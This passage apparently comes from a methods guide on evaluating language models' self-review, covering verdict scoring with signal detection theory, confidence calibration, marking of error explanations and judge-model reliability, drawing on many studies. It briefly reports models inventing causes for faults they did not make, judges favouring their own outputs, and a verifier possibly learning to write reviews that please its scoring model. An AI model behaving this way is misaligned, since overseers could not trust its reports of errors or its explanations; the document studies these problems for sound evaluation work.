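The tester should also read the verdict from the end of the reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judge models that choose the better of two responses. In up to 5.5% of pairs, the judges opened with one choice and switched to the other after reasoning. Three of the judges often didn't open with a choice, and when forced to choose at that point, they mostly picked the response they had seen first.

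A tester can get all three outputs without distorting the flag by splitting the request in two. The tester first asks the model to check the answer and give a verdict, as in the neutral prompt above. After the model replies, the tester asks for its reasons, the location of any fault and the right answer. This second message should follow every verdict, including those where the model called the answer right, so that flagging an answer doesn't create extra work for the model. If the model changes its verdict while explaining it, the tester still counts the first verdict as the flag and records the change separately.

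## Scoring the flag: does the model know which answers are wrong?

At the end of phase two, each answer is right or wrong according to the answer key, and the model has either confirmed or flagged it. The tester counts the answers in each of the four combinations. The table shows these counts for Gemma 3 27B's review of its 7,227 trivia answers. They are approximate because they come from the rounded percentages that Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind report.

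| | Flagged | Confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 567 | 1,204 | 1,771 |
| Right answers | 109 | 5,347 | 5,456 |

The top row gives the detection rate, 567 / 1,771 or 32%. The bottom row gives the false-flag rate, the share of right answers that the model flagged, which is 109 / 5,456 or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that were wrong, is 567 / 676 or 84%. Precision falls when wrong answers are rare, as in the phase one example. The other two rates don't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, because each uses only one row of the table.

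The names for these rates vary between papers. *Verification Mirage* reports that models reviewing their own answers about medical images had an average "false positive rate" of 71%. In that paper, a false positive is a wrong answer that the model accepted, so the average detection rate was 29%.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

An obvious way to combine the counts is to calculate the share of verdicts that match the answer key. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in training data shows up in a model's behaviour, defines self-verification accuracy this way. Gemma's accuracy was (567 + 5,347) / 7,227, or 82%.

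That is less impressive when compared with a model that does no reviewing. Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right, so a model that gave the same answers and never flagged any would score 75.5%. A model that was right 95% of the time and flagged nothing would score 95% and appear to be a much better reviewer than Gemma.

On very hard questions, a model that rejects all its answers has an advantage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points this out for a similar test, which asks models whether they know the answer to a question. If a model gets only 10% of its answers right, it can score 90% by flagging them all as wrong.

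Balanced accuracy fixes this part of the problem. Here it is the average of the detection rate and the share of right answers confirmed, so flagging nothing and flagging everything both score 50%. Gemma scores 65%. But balanced accuracy still depends on how readily a model flags, as well as on how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a model that rates damaged buildings. If many buildings in the test deserve a "Red" rating, a model can improve its recall, accuracy and F1 by calling more buildings red, without getting better at telling which ones deserve it.

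### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates the ability to detect a fault from the tendency to report one. It assumes that the reviewing model has some amount of evidence against each answer. Wrong answers have more evidence against them on average, but the amount varies, so some right answers look worse than some wrong ones. The model flags an answer when the evidence passes a threshold.

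Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence for wrong answers and the average for right ones, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the standard formulas to study when models decide to act. Applied to flags, they are:

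d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-flag rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-flag rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. The result is in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(98%) is about 2 and z(16%) is about −1. Near 0% and 100%, small changes in the percentage change z a lot. Going from 98% to 99% raises z slightly more than going from 50% to 60%.

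A d' of 0 means the model flags right and wrong answers at the same rate. With a criterion of 0, a d' of 1 means a detection rate of 69% and a false-flag rate of 31%, while a d' of 3 means 93% and 7%. A positive criterion means the model is biased against flagging.

For Gemma, the rounded rates give:

d' = z(32%) − z(2%) = −0.47 + 2.05 ≈ 1.6

Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67. Rounding can explain the difference. Their appendix gives the detection rate as 30.8%, and with that rate, a false-flag rate of 1.5% instead of 2% gives 1.67. Half a percentage point changes the result noticeably because the false-flag rate is so close to zero.

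These rates give a criterion (c) of 1.34, a strong reluctance to flag, but Kumaran and colleagues report −1.34. They treat a right answer as the signal and "correct" as the response that reports it, so their negative value means that Gemma says "correct" too readily. Treating a wrong answer as the signal instead changes the sign of c and leaves d' the same.

The next table shows how Gemma would perform with the same sensitivity but different criteria. The first row uses the less rounded rates. The others are calculations that assume bell curves of equal width.

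| Criterion | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Precision | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 (measured) | 31% | 1.5% | 87% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 9% | 69% | 84% |
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 56% | 80% |
| −0.5 | 91% | 37% | 44% | 70% |

The detection rate doubles between the first two rows while accuracy hardly changes. A new prompt could raise Gemma's detection rate from 31% to 80% without making the model any better at telling which answers are wrong. Whether the extra flags are worth having depends on how much work it takes to recheck a right answer and how much harm a missed error does.

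### Similar sensitivity, different detection rates

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,500 trivia questions. They also gave Gemma a different task, MNLI, in which it had to say whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They analysed only the "neutral" MNLI cases, because Gemma almost always confirmed its answers in the others. The criteria below have reversed signs, so a positive value means reluctance to flag.

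| Model and task | Detection rate | False-flag rate | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 31% | 1.5% | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 50% | 5% | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B, neutral MNLI cases | 66% | 45% | 0.53 | −0.15 |

On trivia, Qwen caught half of its errors and Gemma less than a third, but their sensitivity (d') was nearly the same because Qwen flagged answers more readily. On MNLI, Gemma had its highest detection rate but by far its lowest sensitivity, because it also flagged almost half of its right answers. Ranking these results by detection rate reverses their order by d'.

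The comparison between Gemma and Qwen is limited because each model reviewed its own errors. Qwen got more questions wrong (41.5%), and some of its errors may have been easier to spot, which d' can't correct for.

### What moves the criterion

A model's criterion can change with what it is told to expect. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a test in which models judged whether texts came from a person or an AI system. The researchers told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it made no difference, because the model gave nearly every text the same verdict whichever figure it had seen. Sensitivity stayed roughly constant, as the theory assumes. The task was not self-review, but the result resembles Yang's finding that telling models how many errors a passage contained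 changed the number they reported.

Warnings about risk can have a similar effect. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 tasks with two possible answers and told them that one answer carried a high risk. All three shifted their criterion in the direction the risk warranted. A phase-two prompt that stresses how serious missed errors are might therefore raise the detection rate without improving the model's judgement. Comparing d' with and without that emphasis would show whether judgement had improved.

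### When d' is unreliable

d' has no finite value when the false-flag rate is 0% or the detection rate is 100%, because z is infinite at both. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used d' to study whether people could recognise AI teammates, applies the common fix of adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With no false flags among 100 right answers, the corrected rate is 0.5 / 101, or about 0.5%. With none among 1,000, it is about 0.05%. For a model that detects 80% of its errors, d' would be 3.4 in the smaller test and 4.1 in the larger one, although the model behaved identically in both. Very high values of d' can therefore partly reflect the size of the test.

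Small samples also make d' imprecise. With 96 wrong answers, 1,824 right ones and rates like Gemma's, the margin of error on d' is about ±0.3, so a difference of 0.2 between two models could easily be due to chance.

A tester who collects only wrong answers can't calculate d'. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports that QwQ 32B flagged its own flawed reasoning in 17.3% of trials and another model's in 44.1%. All the reasoning in these tests was flawed, so QwQ may have been better at spotting the other model's errors or just more willing to reject that model's work. The other model's errors may also have been easier to spot.

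### Answers that the model did not write

Kumaran and colleagues made a similar comparison with both rates. They had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions: a plausible one, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from a different field. For a question about the capital of Australia, these might be Sydney, Paris and photosynthesis (an invented example). Gemma reviewed each of these answers and its own, all labeled "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer".

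| Answer under review | Wrong answers flagged | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 41% | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Plausible planted answer | 69% | 2.57 | 0.78 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 89% | 3.07 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated | 98% | 5.08 | 0.14 |

Gemma's sensitivity rose as the planted answers became less plausible, and its bias against flagging nearly disappeared. The d' of 5.08 is the least reliable figure in the table. Combined with the criterion, it implies a detection rate of about 99.2%, not the reported 98%, and this close to 100% the difference changes d' by about 0.35.

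The gap between Gemma's own errors and the plausible planted ones is harder to explain. As in Tsui's comparison, the model's own errors all came from questions it had failed, which alone would probably make them harder to judge. The paper's main text attributes Gemma's tendency not to flag errors to the difficulty of the judgement, but a figure caption describes the bias as specific to answers the model generated. The steady change across the three kinds of planted answer supports the first explanation, but this design can't rule out the second.

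*Verification Mirage* handles this problem better. Each of six models reviewed wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and without being told which model had written them. A statistical model then adjusted for some reviewers being more lenient and some models' errors being harder to spot. After this adjustment, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. For instance, a model that accepted half of the wrong answers from other models would accept about 70% of comparable wrong answers of its own at the lower figure and about 90% at the higher one.

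One reason may be that the model repeats its mistake while checking. When these models answered the failed questions again without seeing their first answers, they gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. Solving the problem again would therefore miss most of these errors. Asking about one visible detail that would separate the answer from an alternative worked better. This check rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones, so it discriminated only weakly between them, with a d' of about 0.5.

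These were open models, several of them small, tested on medical images, where a second look may provide little new information. The effect could be much larger or smaller for code or arithmetic.

### Asking for confidence instead of yes or no

A yes/no verdict shows only whether the model's confidence in an answer was above or below a single threshold. If the model instead gives a probability that its answer is right, the tester can set the threshold afterwards. Suppose a model reviews 100 wrong answers and 300 right ones. Flagging every answer given less than 70% confidence flags 25 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, for a detection rate of 25% and a false-flag rate of 5%. Raising the threshold to 90% flags 50 wrong answers and 60 right ones, for rates of 50% and 20%. The tester can report both pairs of rates, or cover every threshold at once with AUROC, which Khullar and colleagues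 applied to ratings of code.

Unlike d', AUROC also needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, as *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) notes. That assumption matters a great deal for Gemma, whose d' comes from a single, very lopsided threshold. If the distributions were the bell curves that d' assumes, a d' of 1.67 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.88. The confidence Gemma stated when it first answered the questions had an AUROC of only 0.74. Gemma may have judged its answers better on a second look, which could explain the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat 1.67 as exact.

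Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early and influential version of this test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled answers from language models with up to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, code and missing words in stories. They then showed the model the question with its "proposed answer", asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True).

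The largest model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the values could be far off. On arithmetic, with a basic prompt, nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones, received a P(True) above 50%. With a yes/no test, the model would have flagged hardly any answers and seemed unable to find its errors, even though a higher threshold would have caught many of them.

Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt made the probabilities much more accurate. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Larger models generally judged their own answers better, but answers from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size. This was early evidence that reviewing another model's work is a different test from reviewing one's own. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models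 without chat training, so their results are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Confidence can rank answers well and still be wrong

Servajean and Servajean give an example in which confidence is useful for ranking answers but misleading as a probability. Their hypothetical model states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is perfect, because a threshold between the two values catches every error and nothing else. But a user who took the 99% literally would expect nearly all of those answers to be right, when all of them are wrong.

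A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Gemma's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words, and that stated confidence doesn't measure the same thing as the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens.

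The Brier score, which Kadavath and colleagues used, covers both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − a)²

Here N is the number of answers, p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The model in the example would score about 0.49 if half of its answers were wrong, despite its perfect AUROC.

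Comparing AUROC between models is also a problem, because a model that is better at a task usually has more information for judging its answers. For tasks with two possible answers, Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d', which is the d' that an ideal judge would need on the original task to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the model's actual d' shows how much of the available information the model used in its ratings, with 1 as the ideal.

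All three models scored between 0.5 and 1 on each of three language tasks. One task was to notice whether the word "the" had been removed from a sentence, and GPT-5's d' on it was more than twice that of the other models. But the researchers could not establish that its lead in using this information was large enough to matter in practice. The measure doesn't suit open-ended questions, so most self-review evaluations can't use it.

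### Internal activity predicted the verdict

Kumaran and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activations at the line break just after the answer, to predict whether its verdict would be Y or N. The classifier's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.80 for the confidence Gemma had stated in phase one. For wrong answers alone, the figures were 0.958 and 0.70.

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at that line break could not depend on the question that followed, which asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma had apparently computed most of its assessment of the answer before it reached that question.

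To test whether the model used this information, the researchers hid the answer by replacing the internal representations of its tokens with averages. On 1,000 questions, d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09, about what guessing would give. Restoring only the activations at the line break, in one middle layer, raised it to 0.89. But removing only those activations while leaving the answer intact had no effect, so the information must also have been available elsewhere.

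Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's internal state holds more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. The classifier's near-perfect 0.986 doesn't prove this, because the classifier predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was right. A prediction of "Y" counted as correct whenever Gemma went on to approve the answer, even if the answer was wrong. The classifier's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but at only 0.46 with the correctness of the answer.

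### Choosing among several of its own answers

A model might struggle to call a single answer wrong but still recognise the best of several. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (AAAI 2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models are better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them. They sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and scored a randomly picked one to measure how well the model generated answers. They then showed the model all the answers, asked for the best one and scored its choice. The second score minus the first is the benefit of choosing.

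The researchers tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on maths problems, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. On average, choosing among their own answers lowered the models' share of correct answers by 0.8 percentage points in maths and 1.0 in trivia. Llama 2 70B Chat fell from 42.5% to 36.6% in maths, while GPT-4 Turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. Only two of the 55 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, both on trivia, with gains of 3.2 points for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper gives the total as 56, but the researchers left out GPT-4 Turbo on the task that GPT-4 marked.

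The result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it may seem, because choosing can help only when some candidates are better than others. If all the answers to a question are wrong, even a perfect judge gains nothing. If only 10% of questions had both right and wrong candidates, and half the candidates were right on each, perfect judgement would raise a model's score by just 5 points. The lack of a significant improvement also doesn't show that the models chose no better than chance, particularly since the strongest ones improved slightly on most tasks.

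In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues made the wrong candidates easier to reject. In trivia, they replaced them with right answers to other questions, and in maths they multiplied or divided them by 100. The models then chose better, and much better on trivia. Like Gemma's results with planted answers, this suggests that a model can judge answers well when the errors are unlike the ones it tends to make.

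A later paper, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and that they also became better at judging other models' solutions. This is compatible with the findings of Jiang and colleagues, who tested models without this training.

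## Scoring the explanation: does the model say what is actually wrong?

A model can flag a faulty answer for a reason that has nothing to do with the fault. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) includes a wrong answer by Google's PaLM 2 that makes a good example. In the problem, razors come in packs of four at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and the shopper has a $2 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost if she buys two packs? The model added the price of both packs, subtracted the coupon and divided the remaining $6 by 8 razors to get 75 cents. But the second pack is free, so she pays only $2 after the coupon, or 25 cents a razor.

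Suppose the model later rejects this answer because "two packs hold only six razors". The flag is right, but the explanation is worthless. Luo and colleagues had models write an analysis before each verdict but compared only the verdict with the answer key, so their test would have given this review full credit. (PaLM 2's actual review did notice the free pack.)

Correct verdicts without good reasons can be common. *ScalePRM* lists them as a separate kind of failure in its instructions for checking reviews of maths solutions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers examined a weak judge model's correct rejections of answers. They called 30% to 75% of these rejections "lucky", depending on the debate format, because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them. The judge was assessing another model's answers, so the share could differ when a model reviews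 its own.

### What is wrong and why it happened

An explanation can include claims about what is wrong with the answer and about why the model made the mistake. A marker can check "The total ignores the free pack" against the question. But the answer alone can't confirm "I was distracted by the coupon", because the model would have written the same answer if it had never taken in the offer.

Even human markers sometimes guess at causes. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about two bank loans. GPT-3.5 listed six steps, such as calculating the total for each loan, but did none of the calculations and then chose the wrong option. The annotator wrote that this "could be due to errors in the deduction process that were not listed". The answer contains no evidence of such a process, so a marker can confirm only that the calculations are missing and the final choice is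 wrong.

Models also readily offer causes for their faults. In the experiment on inserted replies described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 gave "overthinking" as the cause of a reply that somebody else had written.

Testing a claimed cause would take another experiment. The tester could ask the razor question many times with and without the coupon and see whether the model overlooks the offer less often when there is no coupon. The result would show what tends to affect the model, but not what happened in that particular answer. The explanation score should therefore cover only what is wrong with the answer and ignore claims about causes.

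### A marking scheme

A tester can give each explanation three yes/no marks:

- **Place:** it identifies the first step that is wrong.
- **Nature:** it correctly states what is wrong with that step.
- **No invented faults:** it doesn't report any fault that isn't there.

An explanation is sound if it earns all three. The table applies the scheme to three invented explanations of the "75 cents" answer.

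| Explanation | Place | Nature | No invented faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The second pack is free, so she pays $2, not $6." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The $6 total is wrong." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The $6 total ignores the free pack, and two packs hold only six razors." | Yes | Yes | No |

All three explanations would accompany the same correct flag. The vague one shows the user where to look but not what to change. The last one includes the real fault, but a user who trusted all of it would introduce a new mistake. On its own, the claim about six razors would fail on every mark.

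Some testers prefer a single graded score. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice problems in requests for recommendations, awards 2 points for identifying the main cause of the problem, 1 for a related but incomplete or imprecise reason, and 0 for an unrelated one. A single score is quicker to apply, but a score of 1 doesn't show what the explanation lacked.

The exact location of a fault is hard to mark. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), three models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini) marked where chains of reasoning had gone wrong. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases, and their choices fell within one step of each other in 74%. A tester who accepts only an exact match may therefore mark a model down in cases where the markers themselves disagree. It may be fairer to accept a neighbouring step if the explanation describes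 the right fault.

The tester also needs a rule for later steps that depend on a faulty one. In the razor answer, $6 divided by 8 is 75 cents, so only the total is wrong. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), about training Nvidia's Nemotron for olympiad mathematics, includes such a rule. Once a reviewer has identified a wrong step, they can't call the conclusions that depend on it wrong, only "not rigorously demonstrated". Under this rule, calling the division wrong would be inventing a fault.

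The phase-two request can make explanations easier to mark. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) prompts the model to quote the faulty text exactly, give a specific reason and return an empty list if the solution is correct. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires evidence that a marker can check, such as a counterexample or a failing test, which helps when the marker couldn't have found the fault unaided. If the answer has numbered steps, asking for a step number is simpler than asking for an exact quotation. Some studies, such as RealCritic, instead judge an explanation by the correction it leads to.

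### Which answers to include

The tester can divide the number of sound explanations by either of two totals:

share of faults explained = sound explanations / all faulty answers

share of correct flags explained = sound explanations / faulty answers that the model flagged

Suppose two models each have 100 faulty answers. The first flags 60 of them and explains 45 soundly, which is 45% of its faulty answers and 75% of its correct flags. The second flags 20 and explains 18 soundly, which is 18% of its faulty answers and 90% of its correct flags. The second model's explanations are more often sound, but it leaves 82 faulty answers without a sound explanation, compared with 55 for the first. Reporting only one of the percentages would hide one of these differences.

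Explanations of false flags belong in neither share. They describe faults that aren't in the key, and the false-flag rate already counts them. The tester should still read some of them, because the model may have found a real fault that was left out of the key.

One of the answers that Zeng and colleagues collected shows how this can happen. The question asked for the smallest number that leaves certain remainders, and Claude 2 correctly chose 37. But it claimed along the way that 43 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, when the remainder is 3. If the key covered only the final result, a model that correctly explained this error would be marked as raising a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues' annotators also read the reasoning, so their key marks the solution as incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo reviewed the same solution and approved every step.

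### Early benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues collected 5,975 solutions by GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Mistral Medium to questions in mathematics, science, medicine, logic and programming. Annotators decided whether each solution was right and, if it wasn't, recorded the first wrong step and what was wrong with it. The models under test then had to do the same, and Zeng and colleagues separately scored their verdict on the solution, their choice of the first wrong step and their explanation of the error.

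The researchers scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement with the key. They scored the other two parts, the first wrong step and the reason, as shares of all wrong solutions. A reason could count only if the model had also rejected the solution and found the first wrong step. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, shows how often a model that found that step also gave the right reason.

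| Model | Verdict (correlation) | First wrong step found | Step and reason right | Right reason, once the step was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 41.6% | 38.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 0.45 | 31.3% | 23.7% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | 16.9% | 12.7% | 76% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 0.07 | 20.1% | 5.4% | 27% |

DeepSeek Coder 7B found the first wrong step more often than Llama 3 70B, even though its verdicts were barely better than guessing. However, it could seldom explain what was wrong with that step, and Llama 3 70B explained more than twice as many faults. A score based only on locating the first wrong step would have ranked DeepSeek Coder 7B higher.

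Zeng and colleagues also told some of the models that the solutions were wrong. On a sample of wrong solutions, Llama 3 70B's share of correct reasons rose from 9.1% to 25.7%, while GPT-4 Turbo's barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%. Many of Llama's earlier failures had come from judging the solution correct, whereas GPT-4 Turbo often failed to find the fault even when told there was one.

Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models as reviewers on ReaLMistake, their collection of 900 marked answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. In one part of the test, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 reviewed its own answers. It detected 48% of its faulty maths problems, 7% of its faulty checks of claims and 12% of its faulty replies to factual questions. Human experts detected between 82% and 95% on a sample of the same answers. When GPT-4 flagged an answer, it was right 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the task.

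The researchers then checked five models' explanations by hand for 20 answers per task. They separated correct explanations from those that left requirements unchecked, reasoned wrongly or gave no reasons. Claude 3 Opus and a later version of GPT-4 explained their verdicts fairly well, though they still made mistakes, especially on the maths problems. The other three, all open models, more often reasoned wrongly even when their verdicts were right. None of the five had written the answers, and 60 answers per model is a small sample, so these results can't establish how often this happens when models review their own answers.

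Newer systems have since replaced all of these models.

### Evidence from newer models

No study seems to have applied this kind of three-part marking to a current model's own wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, who trained a model to write mathematical proofs and review them. They first trained a reviewer, or verifier, to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score (s′) came to an expert's (s):

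reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it cited didn't exist.

To close this gap, the researchers had experts rate the quality of the reviews and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. Average review quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same, so explanations can evidently improve without the verdicts becoming more accurate. But the same meta-verifier was used to set the reward and to measure the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reviews that this particular model rates highly.

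Shao and colleagues also report that when a model wrote a proof and reviewed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the proof-writing model to review its own work, rewarding it for both an accurate score and a sound explanation. After this training, the model typically identified the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete, although they give no figure for this.

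Other recent results concern models reviewing work they may not have written. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested models on long runs by AI agents, where a fault is much harder to locate than in a short solution. GPT-5.5 found the exact step where a software task went wrong in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps in 48.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the exact step in 26.8% and came within three steps in 45.8%.

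*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a higher figure for a newer model on a different task. GPT-6 Astra marked errors in wrong solutions, and GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same developer, confirmed 42 of a sample of 48 as genuine (87.5%, with a margin of error from about 75% to 94%). No human checked these judgements in the audit, and the sample contained only errors that Astra had reported, so the figure doesn't account for errors Astra missed.

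Locating a fault doesn't prove that a model understands it. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one set, the evidence that models cited in the faulty notes overlapped with the sentence containing the error 69% of the time, against 12.6% for random choice. But the most common failure was to call both notes faulty, and in about 70% of these failed pairs, the model had pointed to the right sentence in the faulty note. A model that flags a sentence whether or not it is wrong can earn the mark for location, so the scheme also requires the model to say what the fault is.

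### Do models know of flaws they don't state?

A model may notice that something is wrong without being able to say what. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tried to measure this. They trained models to summarise what a text said about a topic, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write a criticism naming one. Each model learned all these tasks together, so its judgements and criticisms drew on the same knowledge.

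To compare the abilities on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question and measured three things:

- **Generating (G):** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminating (D):** the quality of the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing (C):** the quality of the answer that looks better after the model has criticised both and a person has judged how valid and severe the criticisms are.

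Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one good answer and one bad one. Picking at random finds the good answer 50 times. If picking by the model's own judgement finds it 80 times and picking by its criticisms finds it 65 times, D − C is 15 points. The model's judgement then reflects something its criticisms don't convey.

Saunders and colleagues found that D was higher than C for summaries and a logic puzzle, but lower for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

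However, the gap doesn't prove that the model knows of a specific flaw it hasn't stated. As the researchers point out, a model could recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often had flaws, and mark a summary down without knowing of any flaw in it. The measure of critiquing also relies on a person to reject bad criticisms, so a model can raise its score by trying objections it has little confidence in. This could shrink the gap or make it negative. Summaries also have no firm answer key, and people agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two criticisms was more helpful.

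The same doubt arises in self-review when a model flags a faulty answer but explains the fault badly. It may have guessed, reacted to a surface clue or known more than it wrote. A tester could then offer the model four explanations, one of them right, and ask it to choose. If it chose correctly much more than 25% of the time, it probably had some knowledge of the faults that it hadn't stated, though seeing the right explanation could also have helped it work them out.

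Incomplete explanations can still be useful. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see a model's criticisms.

### Marking explanations with a judge model

Zeng and colleagues needed more than ten minutes to assess some explanations in chemistry and programming by hand, so they used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. They gave it the annotators' account of the first wrong step, why it was wrong and how to correct it, so that it could compare two explanations without having to find the fault itself. The judge agreed with the researchers on 92 of 100 explanations, including all 33 in biology and medicine but only 10 of 13 in mathematics.

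That 92% agreement is less impressive than it seems, because most of the explanations were probably correct. In a larger sample, the same judge accepted 1,241 of 1,436 explanations, or 86%. If the researchers accepted a similar share of their 100 explanations, a judge that accepted every one would have agreed with them about 86% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues ran two other judges on the larger sample, and each accepted about 90% of the explanations. On programming, though, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 60% and the others about 72%. The researchers treat the similar overall rates as evidence of consistency, but the judges may not have accepted the same explanations.

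GPT-4 Turbo marked the explanations and was also one of the models under test, so it may have favoured its own. The published figures don't show whether it did. Zeng and colleagues mention self-preference as a possible reason why GPT-4 approved so many wrong solutions, but they didn't test this.

A judge may also accept an explanation because it reads well. In the debate study, some judges restated a debater's claim as if they had checked it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss checked answers itself when it saw only one side's case, but took shortcuts when it saw opening statements from both the proposer and the critic. A fluent explanation of a non-existent fault could influence a judge in the same way.

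Several controls can reduce these problems:

- Write down the real fault in each wrong answer before anyone reads the model's explanation, and give this account to the judge. Somebody should check it first. In the loan example, the annotator's own correction chose $383, when the right answer was $382.
- Tell the judge to disregard the flag, so that a right verdict doesn't raise the mark for a bad explanation. A prompt in *Variation in Verification* (2025) gives the judge the correct answer and tells it to ignore the reviewer's verdict and check only the reasoning.
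- Tell the judge whether omissions count. The instructions in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* cover only the faults that a review reports, so a review could get full marks while missing the main fault.
- Use a judge from a different developer than the model under test.
- Include some well-written explanations that are known to be wrong, and count how many the judge accepts.

The tester should also mark a sample by hand and report the judge's accuracy separately for sound and unsound explanations. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound explanations and 40% of unsound ones. If 90% of the explanations are sound, the judge agrees with the human marker 91.5% of the time and accepts 89.5% of the explanations, close to the true share. If only half are sound, the same judge agrees 77.5% of the time and accepts 67.5%, which makes a poor reviewer look much better than it is.

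## Scoring the correction: is the new answer better?

The tester marks the new answers with the same answer key as the first ones. A review can change right answers to wrong ones as well as correct mistakes, so the number of corrected answers alone doesn't show whether the model's answers improved overall.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On review, it flags 100 of its 200 wrong answers and corrects 60 of those. It also flags 40 of its right answers, replaces 30 of them with wrong ones, and gives the same answer again for the other 10.

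| First answer | Right after the review | Wrong after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 770 | 30 |
| Wrong | 60 | 140 |

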